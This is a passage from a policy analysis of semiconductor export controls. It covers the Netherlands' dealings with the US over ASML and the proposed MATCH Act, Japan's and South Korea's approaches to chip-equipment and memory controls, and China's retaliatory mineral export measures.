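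The American controls of October 2022 did not block those sales. In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington to restrict more equipment, but published no terms. In March, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that new licensing rules were coming, without naming China or ASML. From September 1, 2023, the rules required a Dutch licence to export ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines, as well as some equipment that deposits layers on wafers.

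The Dutch rules covered immersion DUV machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometers or less, which excluded two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Overlay measures how precisely a machine places one printed layer on top of another. Small errors matter most when DUV machines make advanced chips, because those chips need repeated exposures.

Less than seven weeks later, Washington put those two models under its own export controls. Its October 2023 rules covered machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometers if they were going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The rules lowered the threshold for American content in these machines from a quarter to zero, so a single American part made a machine subject to US control. But they exempted machines from countries that had put them on their own control lists. The Dutch government did so in September 2024. The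 main effect was that ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for these licences, while what it could sell changed less.

The Dutch government announced its next additions to export controls in January 2025, weeks after new American equipment controls. The Dutch additions took effect in April and covered certain measuring and inspection equipment. ASML expected them to have little effect on its business.

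| Date | Equipment | Who moved first | What the Dutch government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines | Washington, by diplomatic pressure | Withheld ASML's licence for China |
| January 2023 | Advanced chipmaking equipment, with no public list | Washington, after its October 2022 controls | Reached an understanding with the United States and Japan |
| September 2023 | NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines; some deposition equipment | Washington, in the January talks | Required Dutch licences |
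| October 2023 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced Chinese factories | Washington, on its own authority | Nothing at first |
| September 2024 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Washington, eleven months earlier | Took over the licensing |
| April 2025 | Measuring and inspection equipment | Washington, in December 2024 | Required Dutch licences |

The sequence suggests that American pressure explains the timing. Dutch ministers have consistently said that they share Washington's purpose, and the sequence does not show otherwise. But their first list of DUV machines was shorter than the one Washington wanted, which suggests that the two governments disagreed over how far to go.

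### What the MATCH Act would require

By 2026 the Dutch and American governments agreed that ASML should not send China the tools needed for AI chips. They still disagreed about whether it could sell and service some less advanced equipment there, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would settle the question on American terms.

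As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would restrict exports of listed machines and exports to listed factories. The machines include all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay," which would end the distinction between ASML's newer and older models. Within China, ASML could send them only to existing foreign-owned factories. The listed factories are those that make advanced chips and those connected with any Chinese maker of chip equipment or with companies such as SMIC, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

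Under the bill, suppliers could send these factories almost nothing. It applies to any foreign product with any controlled American content, and to any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. The bill covers servicing just as broadly, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

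The original bill sets out this procedure:

1. American officials have 60 days from enactment to list the machines and factories. They must also start asking supplier countries at once to adopt matching controls.
2. After 150 days, they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking concrete steps.
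3. If a country has not complied, Washington applies its own controls to that country's exports. It bars the listed machines from China, bars all covered goods from the listed factories and refuses licences to service equipment there.
4. Washington may lift its controls once the country adopts equivalent ones. If the country later weakens them, American officials must restore their own within 60 days of reaching that conclusion.

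The act would expire after five years. It would let Washington claim authority over the machines themselves or restrict how foreign manufacturers use American components. ASML would find the second method hard to avoid because it makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes this as closing a gap between American and allied controls. An ally that acts in time keeps its own licensing office, but its rules must have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. The Dutch government could therefore keep the job of refusing sales in Dutch hands, but it could not approve a sale that the United States wanted to stop.

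Later versions were somewhat milder. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's lead sponsor, proposed a replacement text within three weeks of introducing it. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days and requires a licence for servicing, but doesn't instruct officials to refuse it. It also treats lax "licensing administration policies or practices" as grounds for restoring American controls, so American officials would be judging the daily work of Dutch licensing officers. In early December the version under negotiation again had a 150-day deadline but still allowed servicing with American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

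### The Dutch campaign and the bill's progress

In written answers in May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands seeks agreement with as many countries as possible, but that each country ultimately decides which export controls its own security requires (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026).

In June Sjoerdsma took this argument to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. This was the second trip by Dutch ministers in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma called it exceptional for a Dutch minister to bring such concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*. He said the two countries wanted the same thing, but that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable.

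On the same trip he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica. The Dutch government thus joined one American project while resisting another, judging them separately. Sterling and Alper called Dutch membership an important win for American diplomacy, but membership brought the Netherlands no visible relief from the MATCH Act. Three weeks later, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said that senators planned to add the act to the annual defense bill.

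Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise in September, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). Then a scandal broke over Megaspeed and the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore. Until then, the MATCH Act had looked unlikely to pass despite support from many in Congress, according to Reiners's *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026). The scandal did not involve ASML, but it weakened Nvidia's influence in Washington and strengthened the lawmakers who wanted tighter controls on China.

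The Dutch government criticized the bill more strongly as it gained support. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures (laws that one country applies to conduct in another) "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On December 2 Jetten criticized the bill beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

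The next day Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. But Democratic senator Ruben Gallego then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). As of December 8, 2026, the act had not become law, and Sjoerdsma was about to return to Washington for two days of talks.

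### What ASML could lose

Reported figures for China's share of ASML's business range from about a fifth to more than a third, mostly because they cover different periods. China provided 33 percent of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China's share of machine sales, excluding servicing, was 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

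The 2026 share, a fifth of revenue, is the better guide to what the MATCH Act would cost ASML. At the 2025 revenue level, that would be about €6.5 billion a year, and more if total sales grow. In October, IO+ reported an estimate of up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk, which is between that amount and the 2025 total. ASML might keep some of these sales, since the bill as introduced exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. It might also lose some without the act, because Chinese customers have already bought large stocks of machines and are trying to replace ASML with domestic suppliers.

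Estimates for servicing seem to differ more. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue in China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could reduce operating income by 16 to 17 percent and revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion based on 2025 revenue. His figure probably also includes lost machine sales, because the bill counts installation as servicing and few factories would buy a complex machine that its maker could neither install nor repair. The loss could be much smaller if American officials licensed servicing instead of banning it, but it would depend on their decisions from year to year.

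ASML also has more than 300 DUV machines working in Chinese factories. They explain why servicing has become as contentious as new sales.

### Servicing and sovereignty

Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years, so a ban on new sales would be slow to hurt them. A servicing ban would work faster, because without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, IO+ reports. The same machines produce Huawei's Ascend chips, which is why FDD Action considers DUV lithography the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain.

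Supporters also argue that the bill is fair because American equipment makers already face restrictions on their Chinese business that ASML does not. Its sponsors promise a "level playing field." This commercial motive gives Dutch officials a reason to suspect that American companies would benefit from the rules, though it does not make the security argument wrong. Washington's decision to license H200 sales to China makes their suspicion easier to understand.

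The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the prospect of Chinese competition. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. If so, ASML would be giving up sales it was going to lose anyway. Dassen argues that restrictions make Chinese rivals develop their tools faster. Critics add that Chinese engineers who can no longer call ASML may take its machines apart, modify them and copy them. Both sides assume that China wants to replace ASML, but they disagree about how much a ban would speed this up and how much it would damage Chinese chipmaking in the meantime. China already had strong reasons to build its own machines after losing access to EUV, which weakens Dassen's argument. But losing servicing would disrupt factories that are running today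 and make the need more urgent.

A servicing ban could also hurt buyers outside China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that lower output at CXMT and YMTC would put upward pressure on memory prices, raising costs for American cloud companies and Europe's AI expansion. ASML would also face a legal conflict. IO+ reports that under decrees adopted in 2026, China could severely punish a foreign company for backing out of a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. Dutch officials recently faced Chinese retaliation in the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands.

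The Dutch sovereignty argument does not depend on these forecasts, because a government could believe that servicing Chinese factories is dangerous and still object to a foreign legislature deciding whether to allow it. Dutch companies would also have to follow a policy that Dutch voters cannot change. The American answer is that one supplier's refusal can make a control ineffective even if all the others accept it, and that the bill lets allies act first.

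The Dutch objection must go beyond sovereignty, however. If sovereignty were the only concern, the Netherlands could adopt the American restrictions as its own, as it did with the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in 2024. It has not offered to do this for all immersion machines or for servicing, preferring to decide case by case, and Sjoerdsma has said that the restrictions themselves go "far, far too far." Reiners traces this to differing interests. European governments want protection from China's industrial power, but they do not share Washington's aim of holding back Chinese AI. They even benefit when Chinese models compete with those of closed American laboratories.

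### Refusing, delaying and bargaining

The Netherlands has not yet had to sustain a refusal in the face of serious consequences. Its opposition to the MATCH Act has done it little harm because the act is not law. When Washington pressed for controls before 2026, the Dutch government eventually adopted most of them, and Washington directly controlled the two machine models the Dutch had left out. This record supports the dependence view more than one would expect given ASML's monopoly.

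The monopoly is hard to use as a threat. If the Dutch government withheld EUV machines from factories that supply American companies, it would hurt ASML's best customers, and ASML would still need American components. Dutch ministers have instead relied on visits, public statements and European support. IO+ reports that some Dutch critics think the ministers have given in too easily for years, considering that ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical influence. The critics' case would be stronger if they could name a threat that would hurt the United States more than the Netherlands.

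Delay has brought clearer benefits. More than four years passed between the refusal of EUV sales and the first Dutch licence requirement for advanced DUV machines, and ASML could fill some existing Chinese orders until the end of 2023. Dutch lithography sales to China rose steeply in 2023 and 2024, which suggests how valuable the extra time was. Chinese chipmakers also benefited, since they now own the machines. Washington concentrated on servicing as a result, so the delay helped create the demand that the Netherlands is now resisting.

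The Dutch have also won some control over how the rules work. In 2024 they took back the licensing of two machine types, and their own controls earned them an exemption from the American equipment rules that December. Sjoerdsma's June meetings in Washington cannot explain the change from refusing all servicing to licensing it, because Baumgartner had proposed that change two months earlier, in April. Earlier lobbying by Dutch diplomats or ASML may have contributed, as may American companies with their own concerns about the bill.

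If the MATCH Act passes, the bargaining will probably move from Congress to the White House. Reiners expects President Trump to have considerable discretion over enforcement and some reason to be lenient, since he has tried to keep good relations with President Xi. Reiners sees room for a deal in which European governments take firmer measures to reduce their dependence on China. An informal promise not to enforce the harshest provisions would protect ASML's sales only while it lasted, and a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress or The Hague.

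## Whether treaty allies follow American controls in full: Japan and South Korea

Neither Japan nor South Korea has copied American export controls in full, although both rely on American troops for their defense. Japan wrote its own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and they restrict servicing and resale less than the American ones do. In South Korea, the United States has worked mainly through Samsung and SK Hynix, because they need American permission to equip their factories in China.

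### Japan's list of 23 kinds of equipment

After October 2022, American officials asked Japan and the Netherlands to introduce restrictions similar to their own, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. Washington needed both countries because China bought more than 60 percent of its chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands combined, DIGITIMES reported. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published draft rules on March 31, took public comments for a month and issued the final rules on May 23. The rules took effect on July 23, almost six weeks before the first Dutch controls on DUV machines.

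Japan's controls cover 23 kinds of equipment. The International Energy Agency's policy entry *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for depositing films on wafers, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The Dutch list was much shorter because Dutch industry concentrates on lithography, while Japanese firms sell machines for most steps of the process. Japan's trade ministry, METI, defined each item by the technology it uses or by a performance threshold, according to the translation in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, so many machines for older kinds of chips need no licence. Software designed for using the listed machines does need one, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls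 on semiconductor related items*.

Japan's chip equipment export rules name no target country. Toh and Ogura's *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China* reported that exporters would face stricter procedures for about 160 destinations, including China, while Japan recognized 42 territories as having adequate controls of their own. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, said the aim was to keep Japanese technology out of military use. NTD's *Japan Tightens Chipmaking Equipment Exports Amid US-China Tech Spat* quotes him as adding, "We don't have one specific country in mind with these measures." Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* records that the government also denied aligning itself with the American measures and stressed that its package differed in content.

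The contents do differ, but the denial is hard to take literally because the rules followed an American request and a three-way understanding. Neutral wording gave Beijing less of a formal grievance and left METI free to approve a sale to China without contradicting its own policy. It also fits Japanese export law, which lists goods and then sorts destinations by how far Japan trusts them. That sorting can also be political. Japan removed South Korea from its most trusted group in 2019, during the dispute over chipmaking chemicals, and put it back on July 21, 2023, two days before the equipment rules began, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023).

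### What Japanese companies can still sell and service

METI expanded the list in 2024 to include scanning electron microscopes for examining chips, technology for gate-all-around transistors (the design in the newest processors) and some quantum-computing items. In January 2025 it proposed controls on more than ten other semiconductor-related items and named more Chinese organizations as buyers requiring extra checks. The proposal came two months after the American equipment rules of December 2024 and within weeks of the similar Dutch announcement.

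In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might use the foreign direct product rule against Tokyo Electron and ASML if the companies kept giving China access to advanced equipment. The equipment rule that the United States issued that December exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea. A Korean toolmaker therefore needed American permission for some machines that a Japanese competitor could ship to the same Chinese factory with a METI licence, or with no licence if the machine was not on Japan's control list.

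Japan's controls are looser than the American ones in two other respects. American controls still apply after an item has been exported, so a buyer in a third country may need a licence to pass it on. Japan's rules do not cover re-export, so once METI has licensed a machine for one country, the owner can send it to another without a second Japanese licence. Hogan Lovells notes, however, that METI can ask the exporter to agree to report such a transfer. The United States also bars its citizens from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without permission, which forced American engineers to leave some of them in 2022. Japan has no equivalent ban, so Japanese engineers can still maintain many machines that their companies have already sold there.

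Nishimura expected the rules to have little effect on the ten or so companies they covered, and Tokyo Electron's accounts support that forecast. China provided about a quarter of the company's sales in the year to March 2023, before the controls, and about 44 percent the following year. The share peaked at almost half in the spring of 2024, then fell to between a third and two-fifths in 2025. Chinese factories were buying equipment for older generations of chips, which the controls mostly did not cover, and stocking up in case the rules tightened. Tokyo Electron may have lost its most advanced Chinese orders because of the controls, but Japan's alignment with the United States did the company little harm at first.

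In October 2025 the House committee on China found that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. The MATCH Act is meant to close the gaps in export controls that allowed these sales. Its ban on immersion DUV machines would affect Nikon, the only company besides ASML that makes them, and its limits on sales and servicing at listed factories would affect every Japanese supplier. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) names Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon as facing the same pressure as ASML.

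The Japanese government has been much less prominent than the Dutch in the fight over the bill. The objections in 葉's account come from Brussels, The Hague and other European capitals, while Japan appears only through its companies. Tokyo may accept the bill's aim, prefer to lobby in private, or be content to let the Dutch take the risk of opposing Congress in public. Letting the Dutch take that risk is attractive for Tokyo because any exemption or softer servicing rule they obtain would probably apply to Japan as well. If the bill passes in anything like its original form, Japan would have to restrict servicing and older immersion machines to keep licensing under METI's control.

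### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

South Korea's two memory companies built large factories in China while American policy still allowed it, before 2022. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes about 40 percent of the company's NAND flash, memory that keeps data when the power is off and that data centers use for storage. SK Hynix makes a large part of its DRAM, or working memory, in Wuxi, and acquired a NAND plant in Dalian when it bought Intel's flash business. The Dalian plant is the only NAND plant of Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary.

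The October 2022 controls required a licence to supply American equipment to Chinese factories making NAND with 128 or more layers, or DRAM below a certain size. The Korean plants were at or beyond these limits. They need American etching machines, spare parts and software, so if Washington had refused licences, they could have fallen behind and eventually shut down. Washington gave both companies a one-year authorization within days of issuing the controls.

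In October 2023 the United States replaced the one-year waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China with validated end-user status, a standing permission that let named factories receive controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. The program dated from 2007 and both companies had long been in it, but the new version covered nearly everything they needed except EUV machines, and it had no expiry date. South Korea's presidential office announced the decision before Washington published it, which suggests Seoul valued it highly.

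| Period | American permission | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year authorization | Controlled equipment for existing plants |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Expanded validated end-user status, with no expiry date | Nearly all American equipment except EUV |
| 2026 | Annual licences | Equipment to keep existing plants running, with a stated policy against expansion and upgrades |
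| 2027 | New annual application | Not public as of early December 2026 |

The indefinite status lasted a little over two years. In late August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced its end in BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. The rule removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Dalian plant still listed under Intel's name, after 120 days' notice. American officials said the old system had put American companies at a disadvantage because they had no such privilege for their own plants in China. President Lee Jae-myung had met President Trump at the White House four days before the announcement, but the meeting evidently did not protect the companies.

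Licensing every shipment would have been slow. American officials estimated that the Korean plants could need up to 1,000 approvals a year, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In December the two governments reached a compromise, which The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* described as an annual licence for each company, issued just before the old status expired on December 31. The companies had to predict a year ahead which machines and parts they would need, even though breakdowns are hard to predict.

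Under the new system, both companies would have to apply again for 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). American law keeps the details of export licences confidential, and neither side had published terms for 2027 by early December 2026. The plants therefore approached the end of the year in much the same position as in 2025.

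### Upgrades, expansion and the New York factory

American policy was to license what Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China needed to operate and to refuse what would expand or upgrade them, but practice in 2026 was less strict. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, reported that Samsung was converting its Xi'an plant from memory chips with roughly 200 layers to chips with 286, with a target of 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK Hynix was moving its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more and had approval for up to 240. More layers store more data on the same area of silicon, so a plant can produce more memory without more floor space or wafers. Samsung said it was complying with American rules and was not adding capacity. It is unclear how much of the necessary equipment Washington had approved.

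Samsung and SK Hynix had commercial reasons to upgrade their Chinese plants quickly. YMTC, the Chinese flash maker, raised its share of the Chinese NAND market from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. A Korean plant that cannot upgrade will lose customers to a Chinese company that can, an outcome Washington does not want either. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two companies were increasing their equipment spending in China through 2027 even as future access became harder to predict. They were also testing Chinese tools as a precaution against tighter American limits on exports and repairs. Those tools cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). The companies were hedging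 without any decision by the Korean state, and if they adopted the tools, Chinese toolmakers would gain two of the most demanding customers in the industry.

Washington was firmer about expansion. SK Hynix wanted to install new equipment in an empty part of its Dalian site, but *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department had held back the licence without formally refusing it. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, partly from the profits of an expanded Dalian site, and made the project conditional on the licence. A tax incentive expiring at the end of the year added urgency, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026).

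Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that the offer failed and Solidigm dropped the New York project on December 4, with the licences still not granted. One person familiar with the decision said a weakening NAND market had contributed, so the licence may not have been the only obstacle. The Megaspeed scandal had also made any favor involving China politically risky. Even so, this is one of the clearest attempts by an allied company to trade investment for an export licence, and Washington did not grant the licence to keep the investment.

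Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that the episode exposes a conflict between two American aims. Washington wants foreign companies to build chip plants in the United States but limits the Chinese business that would help pay for them. Lee notes that China's state-run Global Times quickly urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint about who bears the cost is fair. An American official could answer that Dalian would have supplied Chinese data centers for decades in return for a factory that SK Hynix might have canceled anyway when prices fell.

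In *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, 고 (2026) expects the MATCH Act to burden the Korean companies' Chinese plants, with much depending on the exemptions, but also to slow CXMT and YMTC, the companies' fastest-growing competitors. Korean memory makers may gain customers when Washington restricts YMTC, whereas Dutch toolmakers lose one.

### Micron's customers and high-bandwidth memory

China opened a security review of Micron, the American memory company, in 2023. In April, as President Yoon Suk Yeol was leaving for a state visit to Washington, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up the shortfall if Beijing banned Micron's chips. No American rule required South Korea to do this. The request was meant to reduce the damage to Micron and to show Beijing that it could not punish an American company and simply buy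 from its Korean rivals.

In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. A South Korean vice trade minister responded that Samsung and SK Hynix would decide for themselves what to sell. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, wanted Washington to stop companies from using American export licences to replace Micron's sales. The two Korean companies were operating in China on a one-year American authorization that would expire in October, so they had reason to fear that replacing Micron's sales would jeopardize its renewal.

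Nobody outside the companies can say whether they held back. By October 2025, Micron was reportedly preparing to leave the Chinese server-memory business, and both Korean and Chinese makers had gained from its absence. Seoul gave no public order, and Washington still granted the companies permission without an expiry date five months after the ban. American officials were either satisfied with quiet restraint or decided not to press the point. Either way, South Korea avoided openly siding against China, with few visible consequences.

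High-bandwidth memory left Seoul less room. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls at the time, told a conference in Washington in September 2024 that Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies. Three months later the United States imposed its own control. The rule measures a stack's bandwidth, or how much data it can move each second, against the area it covers, and requires a licence above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimeters:

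819 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

That was well over the limit, as was every other HBM stack in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to memory made in South Korea with American tools, so the control did not depend on a Korean law.

Samsung was more exposed than SK Hynix to American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM and reportedly provided about 30 percent of its HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, while SK Hynix sold most of its output to Nvidia. The Korean government said the effect would be limited, and that soon looked right, because the boom in AI chips elsewhere let manufacturers sell nearly all the HBM they made. The controls probably hurt China more than South Korea, because Huawei needs HBM for its Ascend chips. Korean HBM can still reach China inside American processors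 such as Nvidia's H200, even though Korean suppliers may not sell it to Chinese users directly.

### Chips and data centers in return

Japan and South Korea have kept nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, which most countries with AI ambitions would value more than any single investment.

American companies have also announced large investments in both countries. In early 2024, Amazon said it would spend about $15 billion on cloud infrastructure in Japan by 2027, Microsoft announced $2.9 billion over two years, and Oracle announced $8 billion over ten. In South Korea, Amazon and SK Group agreed in 2025 to build a large AI data center in Ulsan, and Amazon later promised at least $5 billion more by 2031.

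Nvidia made the biggest announcement during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, when it pledged to sell South Korea about 260,000 processors over several years. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai were each to receive up to 50,000, and the internet company Naver 60,000. The total is roughly twelve times the number of B200s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a second-tier country through 2027. The Korean buyers have to find the money, electricity and buildings. Days later, Trump alarmed Korean commentators by saying in a television interview that other countries would not get Nvidia's most advanced chips, but no such rule followed for South Korea.

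There is little evidence that these deals were payment for cooperation on export controls. American cloud companies go where they find customers and electricity, and they have also invested heavily in Malaysia, which had no equipment controls to offer. Nvidia's pledge came two months after Washington revoked the status of the Korean companies' factories in China, so American policy toward these companies was tightening in China while it stayed open in Korea. In 2025, Japan also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, in exchange for lower American tariffs. These sums far exceed the data-center deals but had no formal link to export controls.

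Japan and South Korea did not have to cut their commercial ties with China to get access to chips. Tokyo Electron kept selling in China, and South Korean memory plants there kept running. Washington asked for limits on particular goods and left most other trade alone. For these two states, this supports the layered view over the exclusivity view.

### Alliance, factory location or market exposure

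The alliance with the United States explains the similarities between Japan and South Korea better than their differences. Both have mutual defense treaties with the United States, both were in the top tier for chip access, and neither has campaigned publicly against American controls as the Dutch have. But Japan wrote a broad control list of its own in 2023 and won the exemption of December 2024, while South Korea did neither.

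The location of the factories better explains the difference. Tokyo Electron and Nikon build their machines mainly in Japan, so Washington had to persuade METI or claim authority over Japanese exports. Samsung and SK Hynix had billions of dollars of equipment in China that depended on American parts, so Washington could regulate them directly. Taiwan's TSMC received much the same treatment as the Korean companies, even though the United States has no mutual defense treaty with Taiwan, because it also had a factory in China with validated end-user status. The factory, in Nanjing, lost that status on the same day as the Korean companies' factories and also moved to annual licensing.

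A state's exposure to the Chinese market is a poor predictor of whether it will comply with American controls. Tokyo Electron earned a larger share of its sales in China than ASML did in several of these years, yet Japan adopted controls before the Netherlands. Exposure does help explain the limits of what each country did. Japan left most equipment for older chips off its list, and South Korea declined to give its companies public instructions about Micron's customers. The HBM controls caused less dispute because SK Hynix had less to lose from them.

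But location cannot explain everything, because Washington also controlled the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. The rule of November 2026 had a similar effect on Samsung's foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies. Chinese customers could previously avoid a licence if an independent packaging or testing company confirmed that their chips fell outside the controls. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that Washington had sharply narrowed this route and that Korean packaging companies feared losing work too.

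Samsung told Chinese customers that it would stop shipping some advanced chips until it had American licences, according to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The customers reportedly included Baidu's chip business and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Other shipments to them continued, and the quantity affected is unknown. Washington had announced the export control rule on November 16, and newspapers had reported Samsung's decision by November 19, the day the rule took effect. The decision did not require a vote in the Korean parliament or an order from a Korean ministry.

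## Whether siding with Washington brings Chinese punishment

China has punished two middle powers severely since 2022, but export controls on chipmaking equipment did not trigger either punishment. In October 2025 China blocked a Dutch chipmaker's exports from China after the Dutch government gave itself power over the Chinese-owned company. In 2026 it stopped selling several minerals to Japan after the Japanese prime minister spoke of a possible military response to a conflict over Taiwan. Other Chinese mineral controls also hurt middle powers, but they applied to buyers everywhere, and China imposed most of them in response to American measures.

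| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it | What the affected governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | American, Japanese and Dutch equipment controls | Kept their controls |
| 2024 | Reported private warnings to Tokyo | Talks on tighter equipment controls | Japan proposed more controls in 2025 but left servicing alone |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, all destinations | American tariffs | No known change in chip policy |
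| October 2025 | Halt to exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants | Dutch order giving a minister power over Nexperia | The Netherlands suspended the order after 50 days |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Washington and Beijing suspended both measures |
| From January 2026 | Limits on dual-use exports to Japan | Remarks on Taiwan | Japan did not retract the remarks |

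### Gallium, germanium and the warnings to Tokyo

On July 3, 2023, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August 1. Gallium goes into radio and power chips, and germanium into optical fiber and infrared lenses. The Dutch government had published its first controls on DUV machines three days earlier, and Japan's were to take effect in July. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, but shipments resumed in the autumn as officials issued licences.

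The timing of China's export controls on gallium and germanium fits retaliation against the Netherlands and Japan, but it fits a message to Washington equally well, since Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen was about to visit Beijing. The Chinese government said it was not targeting any particular country, and buyers in countries that had imposed no restrictions faced the same paperwork. Licensing records could settle the question if they showed that Dutch and Japanese buyers waited longer than others who wanted the metals for similar uses.

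China's next step targeted the United States. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers. WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025) reports that Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that it later extended the suspension to January 27, 2027. The ban also forbade companies in third countries from passing these Chinese materials on to American customers, so a Japanese or Korean trader had to follow a Chinese re-export rule as well as the American ones.

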